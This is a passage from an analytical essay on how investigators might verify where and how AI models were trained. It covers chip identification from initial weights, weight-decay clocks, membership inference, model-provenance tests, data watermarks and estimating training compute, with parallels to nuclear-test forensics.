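Suspicions about DeepSeek were almost a year old when DePue published. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged route: data centres in countries that allowed the sale installed the chips and passed an inspection, then someone dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Nvidia called the claims far-fetched, according to *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’* (Alleyne, 2025).

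In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but would not say how the government knew. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). DeepSeek did not respond and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy objected in general terms to the United States politicising trade and technology.

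DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro two months later. If the official meant these models, the prediction was wrong about at least one indicator, because V4-Flash still had hundreds of rows of intact starting values. The official did not say which indicators DeepSeek would remove, so the company may have removed others. The most likely explanation for the intact rows is that nobody at DeepSeek realised unused rows could identify a chip.

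DePue's analysis supports the official's claim about the type of chip without relying on secret intelligence. Other governments can therefore check it for themselves, whereas in February they had to take an unnamed official's word. But the analysis gives no evidence that the chips were in Inner Mongolia, and only indirect evidence that they were used for the training.

Traces of the starting values may also be harder to find in future models, because developers now know about them and could avoid leaving them. A developer who pays no attention will leave these traces, whereas a fission explosion produces xenon however careful the tester is. The traces in models that are already public will stay readable, since thousands of people may have copies of those models.

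### Why the trace cannot single out one chip

All GB200s have the same number of cores available to PyTorch, so two of them in different countries will produce identical starting values from the same seed. A match could therefore never show that Moonshot had used a particular server.

DePue's method can't always identify the model of chip either. The H100 SXM, the H200 and the H800 all have 132 cores. The distinction matters because Nvidia designed the H800 for sale in China under the export rules of the time, which barred the H100. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. The method confirms that the starting values fit the Hopper family, but they would look the same if DeepSeek had used smuggled H100s.

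Small differences in arithmetic might in principle also reveal which type of chip trained the model. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different GPUs, even under a setting that should make the output reproducible. Such rounding differences would also affect every update in a training run, so the last digits of the finished weights depend partly on the chips used. To identify the type of chip, though, an investigator would have to repeat the run on each candidate and compare the results, which requires the training transcript.

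Even that would identify only the type of chip. Two chips of the same type differ slightly in speed and power use because of manufacturing variations, but if both work properly, they get the same answer to the same calculation. A faulty chip might occasionally make mistakes, but its errors would be mixed with the work of perhaps thousands of other chips, and probably no one could find them in the finished model. To identify individual chips, an inspector would still need the serial numbers on the boards or a record of them.

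### Shrinking weights as a clock

Recovering the starting values makes another measurement possible, and it works much like dating an explosion from xenon. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each update to stop weights from growing too large. If $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at update $t$, $g$ the slope and $d$ the strength of the weight decay, the basic update becomes

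$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t d)\,w_t - \eta_t\, g$$

For a weight whose slope is always zero, the last term disappears. All that happens to it is a long series of small reductions:

$$\frac{w_{\text{final}}}{w_{\text{start}}} = \prod_t (1-\eta_t d) \approx e^{-d\sum_t \eta_t}$$

An investigator who knows the weight's starting value, its final value and $d$ can therefore calculate the sum of the learning rates over the whole run:

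$$\sum_t \eta_t \approx \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{w_{\text{start}}}{w_{\text{final}}}$$

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tests how well AI models can work directly on other networks' weights. Some of the small networks it uses learned from a standard set of 1,797 handwritten digits. Each image has 64 pixels, and the same three are blank in every image. In a network that gives each pixel its own weights, the slope for a weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel, so the weights for a blank pixel have a slope of zero throughout training.

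With a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, PyTorch's defaults for a common training rule, each update multiplies such a network's blank-pixel weights by 0.99999. After 392 updates, they have 99.6088% of their starting size. An investigator who knew the starting values and the two settings could calculate the number of updates from the finished weights. Benchmark designers have to watch for such leftovers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani checked their tasks for accidental clues, including any in how the files stored numbers.

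A larger, hypothetical run makes 100,000 updates with an average learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rates add up to 20, and multiplying by the weight decay gives an exponent of 2, so an unused weight ends up at $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of its starting value. Its effective half-life is about 34,700 updates.

Xenon's half-life is fixed, but the developer chooses the half-life of an unused weight and usually changes the learning rate during the run. The remaining fraction of the weight therefore reflects the sum of the learning rates over all updates, and does not directly give the number of updates or days. The same 13.5% would result from 50,000 updates at an average learning rate of 0.0004 or from 200,000 at 0.0001. An investigator needs the developer's schedule of learning rates, which a technical report may give, to work out the number of updates. That number would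 help to establish the size of the run but would not identify the chips that carried out the updates.

The clock works only if several other conditions hold. One is that the slope must be zero or very nearly zero. Unused tokens meet this condition in the table that a model uses to read text, but usually not in the table it uses to score the next token, because training pushes down the scores of tokens that don't appear. Some models use one table for both jobs, so their unused rows change during training.

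Weight decay must also apply to the rows in question, and developers often exempt the token table. The 445 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that matched bit for bit had apparently not shrunk at all. That makes them excellent evidence of the seed and the chip, but they can't be used to estimate how long training ran.

Many published models store each weight in two bytes, in a format where neighbouring values differ by 0.4 to 0.8%. A shrinkage of 0.4% would hardly show in one weight, but averaging over a row of several thousand would reveal it. If training also used this format, without keeping a more precise copy of the weights, rounding would cancel a reduction of 0.001% at each update and the weight would never shrink.

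Finally, the investigator needs to know how large the starting values were. The seed gives only their pattern, which the program multiplies by a scale that the developer chooses. The scale doesn't affect a correlation, so an investigator can find the seed without knowing the scale. But the investigator needs the scale to read the clock, because a row that started small looks the same as one that started large and shrank. Developers often publish the scale in a settings file, but the investigator would have to trust that the file is accurate.

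This problem can be avoided if the developer has published two versions of a model from the same run. Dividing the later version's unused weights by the earlier version's cancels the scale, much as dividing the amount of one xenon isotope by that of another cancels the dilution by the wind, and leaves only the shrinkage between the two versions. If Kimi K3.1-Pro is K3 with more training, and if Moonshot applied weight decay to the 13 surviving rows, comparing those rows could show the sum of the learning rates over the extra training. No test of this method on a large language model seems to have been published, and it would be sensible to try it first on Olmo 3 or another model with complete public logs.

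## Traces of training data and parent models

Starting values survive best in weights that training barely changed, while the other weights carry traces of the text the model learned from. An investigator can sometimes find these traces just by questioning the model. The weights can also show that a model began as a copy of another one. Training such a copy may have taken very little computing, because someone else had already done the large training run.

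### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probabilities a model gives to the texts it trains on, so the simplest test averages the probabilities of the text's tokens and treats a high average as a sign that the model was trained on it. But some texts, such as standard legal notices, are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them. Better tests compare the model's probabilities with those of a reference model that wasn't trained on the text.

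Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, which preceded Olmo 3 and have between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. The best tests averaged 0.68. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off.

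Older studies often reported scores of about 0.8. They compared texts written before a model's training with texts written after it, so a test could succeed by detecting differences in date or style. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, some scores changed by as much as 0.42.

A test that uses more compute does not help much. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, the largest with about a billion weights. Their test's scores stayed below 0.7 when a model trained on each text once, as is normal. When a small model trained on half as many texts twice each, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74. This fits the explanation in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) that larger models train on more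 data with fewer repeats, so each text leaves a weaker signal.

OLMo 2 allows a cleaner measurement because outsiders can reconstruct the exact order of its training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the smallest model's training with about 7,800 documents inserted. They chose each document at random from a pair of similar length, type and difficulty. They used the Allen Institute's own run, without the insertions, as the reference.

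Training once on a new document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average, after subtracting the change in its partner. This gave an AUC of 0.77, which was not enough to determine whether the model had trained on a particular document. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test identified only 3.8% of the seen ones. If the model had trained on 200 of 100,000 documents, the test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about a thousand.

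Collections are much easier to detect. Thirteen pairs of documents gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But the investigator needs matching documents that the model has not seen and a reference run with a nearly identical recipe. If the only reference is the checkpoint from before the insertions, the investigator needs 87 pairs. For most models, an investigator would have neither the reference run nor the earlier checkpoint.

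The signal fades as training continues. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. Post-training weakened the signal less, leaving 89% of the average effect. Repetition strengthens the trace. The test detected 6% of scientific papers after one copy and 79% after eight, but these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each repetition level.

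The experiment also showed how an investigator could wrongly accuse a developer. Scientific papers that neither run had trained on in this stage still became more probable in the second run, apparently because it had trained on more papers like them. This shift was nearly twice the effect of training on a particular paper. Without well-matched documents for comparison, an investigator could easily mistake training on similar texts for training on the texts in question.

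Even a reliable match proves little about the run. It sets the earliest date the run could have happened, since a model can't train on a text before somebody writes it. But it doesn't show how much computing the run used, and the model may have inherited the trace from an earlier model.

### Training order as a fingerprint

The fading that weakens membership inference also makes it possible to test whether a model descends from a particular training run. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) named this test after the palimpsest, a parchment scraped clean and written on again, with faint traces of the older text still visible.

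Suppose a developer suspects that a rival's chatbot is a modified copy of its own model. The developer takes a large random sample of texts from its training data and notes when each one appeared in the run. It then measures how probable each text is under the rival's model. To allow for texts that are easy to predict, it divides this by the probability under an unrelated reference model. If the rival's model is a copy, texts from late in the run should tend to score higher, because the model remembers them better. The test calculates the rank correlation, a measure of how closely two orderings agree, between

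$$\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)} \quad\text{and}\quad t_i$$

where $x_i$ is a text and $t_i$ is its place in the run.

Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so a model unrelated to the run can favour the later texts only by luck, even if it trained on the same texts in another order. The shuffle also lets us calculate how likely luck is to produce a given correlation. As with the starting values, even a tiny correlation is strong evidence if the sample is large enough. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically measured correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero. The probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least that large (the p-value) is then about one in $10^{23}$.

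The team tested more than 40 models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. Four of the exceptions came from Pythia models with only 1.4 billion weights. In three of those four, the trace had faded, but the model had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test also revealed a labelling mistake in one of the Pythia models, which researchers often use to study how training works. Its developers had labelled it as trained on a data set without duplicates, but what it had memorized matched the order of the original data set, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

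A trace of the order in which a model saw its training data can survive much further training. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens. By then, detecting it with a p-value below one in 10,000 took 256 million tokens of queries.

The test requires the original run's training data in order, which usually only the developer has. A government can't use it to find a secret run, because it would need records from that run. It could only check whether a model descends from a known run whose developer cooperates. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to keep most of its data private could disclose the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

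An outside judge would also need proof that the developer had fixed the order in advance. Otherwise a dishonest accuser could query the rival's model first and then arrange its own texts to fit the outputs. Records that a developer commits to during training could prevent this.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from its writing alone, such as posts from a social-media account. One method, which counts the phrases that the writing shares with each part of the training data, needs a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.002 with 6.4 million.

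A second method needs much less text. The developer goes back to a late checkpoint and repeats the end of the run several times with the data in new orders, producing sibling models. The developer then checks whether the suspect model's text is more probable under the original model than under the siblings. With models of 3 million weights, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, 640 tokens and two siblings gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the results varied widely between trials. In the 3-million-weight models, the test lost its power once the suspect had been trained further on 1% as many documents as the original run used.

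### Comparing two sets of weights

If a model and its suspected parent are both public, an investigator can compare them without any training data. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of interchangeable units. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, does not change the model's answers, so their order is arbitrary and comes from the starting values. Further training changes the units but not their order.

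*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether two models are related. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, each unit tends to match the unit in the same position. For unrelated models, every order of matches is equally likely, so the p-value is exact here too. Among 21 models with the design of Meta's Llama 2, the test found all 69 related pairs. One of the descendants had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

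A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. This version still worked after shuffling, and even after the team retrained whole layers from scratch, but it does not give exact p-values.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, deal with shuffling by multiplying the weights that lead into and out of the units, so the order of the units doesn't matter. They then subtract a pattern that all trained models of this kind share. In tests mostly on small models, the resulting score separated descendants from unrelated models without error, and it sorted ten public models correctly. It can't show which of two related models came first.

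A company can also train a new model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Both of these methods would class the two models as unrelated, because the new one began from its own starting values. They could not have settled the allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5.

South Korea had to judge evidence of this kind in January 2026, during a government competition to develop national AI models. Teams had to train their models from scratch. One entry was Upstage's Solar Open 100B. Ko Suk-hyun, who runs another AI company, reported that some of its weights had a cosine similarity of 96.8% with those of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 100% means exactly the same direction.

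The weights in question only rescale signals inside the model, and they tend to be positive numbers of similar size. For two unrelated lists with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

If $s$ is 18% of $m$, this comes to about 97%, so one might expect the reported figure from two unrelated models. Subtracting the average first removes the effect, and KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage found no meaningful overlap using a measure that does this. The company also showed its training logs, checkpoints and error curves at a public session on 2 January. Ko apologised the next day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

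Another accusation in the same competition turned out to be right. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) describes an analysis that found 99.51% similarity between the image-processing part of Naver Cloud's model and the corresponding part of an Alibaba model. Most weights in such a component scatter around zero, so two unrelated components would score close to 0%. The government found that Naver had used Alibaba's weights unmodified, according to The Asia Business Daily. It dropped the company from the competition for failing to train from newly initialised weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

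Proof that a model was derived from another can thus show that its developer did not do all the training it claimed. Failing to find a match does not prove that the developer did, because the parent may be an unpublished model.

### Recovering the mix of data sources

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each source. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller data set. Their method needs the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and blends them in different proportions to imitate 15 stages of the training in between.

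At each stage, the program takes sample texts from every candidate source and calculates which way training on them would push the weights. Sources that would push the weights towards those of the finished model probably made up more of the data. A small neural network, trained on examples with known mixes, then uses these calculations to estimate each source's share of the data.

The team tested this on BERT and GPT-2 Small, models from 2018 and 2019 with little more than 100 million weights each. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 texts at a time, using categories such as news topics or review ratings as the "sources". The estimated shares were wrong by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares.

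The method requires the parent model and samples from the same sources, which a foreign government would rarely have. It recovers only the mix of data used in fine-tuning, not the mix used in the much larger run that produced the parent. Huang and colleagues leave its use on large models to future work.

### Radioactive data and watermarks

People who expect others to train on their data can mark it beforehand. Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed this for images in *Radioactive data* (2020). The name is an analogy to the radioactive tracers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body.

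The researchers picked a random direction for each category of image and altered the pictures very slightly, so that an image-recognition network's internal representation of them shifted in that direction. When a network was later trained on the pictures, its weights shifted in the same direction. With hundreds of possible directions, an unrelated network's weights would hardly ever line up with the chosen one by chance. The p-value for this alignment was below one in 10,000 even when only 1% of the training images had been altered.

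Text can carry a watermark instead. As a language model writes, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into two lists, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up the same preferences. If the model's weights were public, they could detect these preferences with a p-value below one in 100,000 when 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

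In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander and another group of colleagues later applied the idea to the test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. They rewrote such questions with a watermarking model, then trained models with a billion weights from scratch on data that included the rewritten questions. They could detect the contamination once it was strong enough to improve a model's test results.

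If Claude's outputs had carried a watermark of this kind, it could have helped with the allegation against Moonshot, since distillation would pass it on. The watermark might not have lasted, though, because Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks that a model has learned. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of schemes for marking the models themselves, none of which reliably survived fine-tuning and the removal of less important weights.

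Banaei and colleagues' experiment suggests an alternative to watermarks. A publisher could write documents in pairs, put one from each pair online, chosen by coin flip, and keep the other private. If a model later favoured the published documents, chance would be unlikely to explain it. The publisher would still need a good reference model and would have to start before the training run.

### When the weights are secret

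Companies offer many of the strongest models only as a service, so outsiders can query them but can't examine the weights. The table shows which tests outsiders can still run as their access decreases.

| What outsiders can get | Tests that may still work | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All of those above | A possible parent's weights, or the items below |
| Answers with token probabilities | Membership inference, training order, watermarks | Texts to test, the ordered data or the watermark key |
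| Answers only | Training order, watermarks | The ordered data or the key, and more queries |
| Stray text | Text-only training-order test | The ordered data, and a late checkpoint for the more sensitive method |
| Nothing | None | |

Users can estimate a model's token probabilities even if the service returns only text. Kuditipudi and colleagues gave an OLMo model 16-token passages from 3 million of its training texts and checked whether it continued each one with the right token. One attempt per passage gave a p-value of 0.00016. They also estimated that testing OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 mini, through a service that does return probabilities, would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices.

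Comparing two models' answers directly does not require ordered data, but it is less reliable. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure how often two models produce the same next token and compare that rate with the rate for models known to be unrelated. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on two Pythia models from separate runs on nearly the same data. The two agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while a descendant of one of them agreed with its parent on 77.1%. The method would have classified the separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about one in 100,000.

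If a state keeps a model to itself and none of its text gets out, no one outside can run these tests. A leak of the weights would make them possible, even years later. Leaked text would help much less, because it could only link the secret model to a known run whose developer cooperated.

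## Estimating the computing used from the finished model

The European and Californian thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP depend on the size of a training run, which none of the tests described so far measures. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on Anthropic's training data. If a developer says that a model stayed below such a threshold, a regulator with a copy of the model could try to check by calculating the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, or by working backwards from how capable the model is.

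### Weights times tokens

A standard rule of thumb gives the training compute $C$ of a language model as

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it trained on. To process a token, the chips multiply each of those weights by a number and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Calculating the slopes takes about four more. The rule leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones in the same passage, which adds up when the passages are long.

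For Olmo 3's main stage, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little over a quarter of the ceiling calculated earlier from the GPU-hours.

$N$ is often much smaller than the total number of weights. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion per token, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Using the total in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 27.

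Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can work out $N$ from the files and the settings that come with them. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, outsiders had to guess $N$. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that the model used 16 of its 896 experts at a time and estimated that it had 50 billion active weights, less than half the real number.

$D$ is much harder to find. A model's files are the same size whether it trained on one trillion tokens or twenty, and there seems to be no reliable way to work out the number from the weights. An investigator might be able to calculate the number of updates from how much unused weights shrank, but only if they know the developer's settings. Otherwise they have to rely on what the developer discloses. Moonshot's report on an earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens,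 which works out to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA's description of K3 lists the size of the text training data as "Undisclosed".

### A check on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek disclosed both numbers for its V3 model: 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

To turn this into chip-hours, an investigator needs the speed of the chips and the share of it that the run achieved. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 35% of that speed, the run takes

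$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{0.35 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.6\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips and about 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage, so the estimate is within a few per cent.

The match is partly luck. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the H800 is twice as fast. An investigator who knew this and still assumed 35% of top speed would have estimated 1.3 million chip-hours, half the reported number.

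DeepSeek also supplied the inputs. If the company had claimed half as many tokens, the estimate would have halved, and nothing in the weights would obviously have contradicted the claim. The check therefore supports the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that an outsider could catch a developer who lied about the size of a run.

Unemployment Labs reports the same kind of check, which gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3. By the calculation above, training V3 on that many chips would take 44 to 55 days. For most of the 2026 models, DePue assumes a run of two to three months. The same assumption would have given only 1,200 to 1,800 chips for V3, so knowing how long a run lasted helps a great deal in estimating the number of chips.

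### How wide the estimates are for newer models

DePue's estimates for five of the Chinese models that matched Blackwell come with very wide ranges.

| Model | Best estimate (GPUs) | Range (GPUs) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 10 |
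| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 16 |

The top of Kimi K3's range is eight times the bottom. The length of the run explains little of this, because shortening it from three months to two raises the number of chips by only half. The number of active weights is known because the weights are public. Most of the uncertainty must therefore come from the amount of training data and from how fast the chips actually worked, which depends partly on the number format.

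For K3, the amount of training data is probably the larger problem. If 2,500 Blackwell GPUs ran for 75 days at 35% of their top 16-bit speed, they did about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Dividing that by six times 104 billion gives roughly 20 trillion tokens. All else equal, 1,000 GPUs would imply 8 trillion tokens and 8,000 would imply 65 trillion. The low figure looks unlikely for a company that had used 15.5 trillion a year earlier, so the amount of training data probably doesn't account for the whole range.

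Of these two uncertainties, only the amount of training data affects whether K3 crossed a legal threshold set in operations. If the chips worked less efficiently than DePue assumes, Moonshot needed more of them, but the number of operations stays the same. If it trained on more data, it needed more chips and more operations. By the rule of thumb, K3 would have reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens, barely more than K2 used. Whether its main stage alone crossed that threshold depends on how many tokens it used, which Moonshot hasn't published.

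### From capability back to compute

If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders don't know $N$ either. They can still test the model through its public service. For years, test scores gave a rough idea of a model's training compute, because bigger runs fairly predictably produced better models. An investigator could find older models with similar scores and known compute, and assume the new one had used about as much.

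A model's capability is an unreliable guide to the compute used to train it, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines the results of many tests into one scale of capability, estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate held, a result that took 10^26 FLOP one year would take 1.7 × 10^25 the next and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. An investigator who assumed that a new model used as much compute as an equally capable one from two years earlier would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 36.

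Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones, so correcting for the average rate wouldn't fully solve the problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which mixtures of experts might save 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. The right correction for a secret run would then depend on its size, which is what the investigator is trying to find out.

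In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote that many of the models had used much less, as 机器之心 reports. Outsiders can't verify this because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. The company had made a similar correction in early 2025, when it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes Mollick's note on his blog.

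In a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the outside estimator Vladimir Nesov explained how the disclosure changed his numbers. He had guessed the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models partly from the likely cost of running them. The table gives his assumptions before and after the disclosure, with the compute that the rule of thumb implies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
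| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Implied compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Size of cluster | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The compute fell by a factor of four but the cluster size only by half, because chips do 16-bit arithmetic more slowly. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, and Nesov needed the company's own statement to choose between them. He also points out that "most" allows exceptions, and thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10^26.

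backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored one might be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, for example, matching it would still take 10^26. At 35% of top speed, that would occupy about 20,000 Blackwell GPUs for 75 days. This is still a large cluster, but a threshold set at the original model's compute would miss the run.

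### Capability that comes from elsewhere

Reinforcement learning also complicates the estimate. Developers use it after the main training stage, called pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This can greatly improve a model without improving its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text before the later stages. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

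Two OpenAI models ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. GPT-4.5 predicted text better, with a loss of 0.876 against o3's 0.902. But o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149 on the index against GPT-4.5's 137. An investigator who judged by capability would probably have guessed that o3 had the larger pretraining run.

Reinforcement learning also uses computing, sometimes a great deal, and the rule of thumb misses it if $D$ counts only pretraining tokens. The model has to generate attempts before it can be trained on them, and both steps use computing. An investigator would need to know how many attempts the model generated and how long they were, but developers seldom publish these figures.

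A model distilled from a stronger one also gains capability from the stronger model's training run, but that computing isn't counted in the distilled model's total. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's outputs, as Kratsios alleged, K3's scores would partly reflect Anthropic's computing. This can also happen within one company. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have improved a version of Opus by distilling it from Mythos, though this is a guess.

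Generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, also takes computing that the finished model's $N$ and $D$ don't show. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight, so a model with 500 billion active weights would use 10^24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. Less computing now goes into the single run that produces a model, but Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

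### Pretraining loss

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it avoids some of these difficulties and should track pretraining compute more closely than test scores do. But better methods can also lower the loss, and recent data from OpenAI show how hard it is to separate their effect from that of more computing.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, covers 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own unpublished code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone who applied the earlier trend to the later models would conclude that OpenAI had done seven years of scaling in one year. METR estimates that the acceleration was four- to tenfold, but Radar Digital notes that capability scores did not speed up to match.

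The fall in loss may have a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by applying two years of research at once to several larger runs. This is plausible, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If so, research and extra computing together lowered the loss, and we can't tell from the loss alone how much each contributed.

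Outsiders usually can't measure this loss, because developers often release only the finished model, and later training changes its predictions. Companies also use different texts, so Anthropic's losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's. And if regulators inferred compute from loss, developers could distort the loss. 机器之心 summarises Kaplan's warning that a company could make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end, without weakening the final product.

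### Why yield is easier to estimate

Investigators of a nuclear test have a better way to measure size, because they don't need the residue. They estimate the yield from seismic waves, with a formula of the form

$$m = a + 0.75 \log_{10} Y$$

where $m$ is the magnitude, $Y$ the yield in kilotons and $a$ a constant that depends mainly on the rock. The strength of the waves comes from the explosion itself, and engineering improvements can't make a 100-kiloton bomb shake the ground like a 10-kiloton one, although a tester could muffle it by exploding it in a large cavity.

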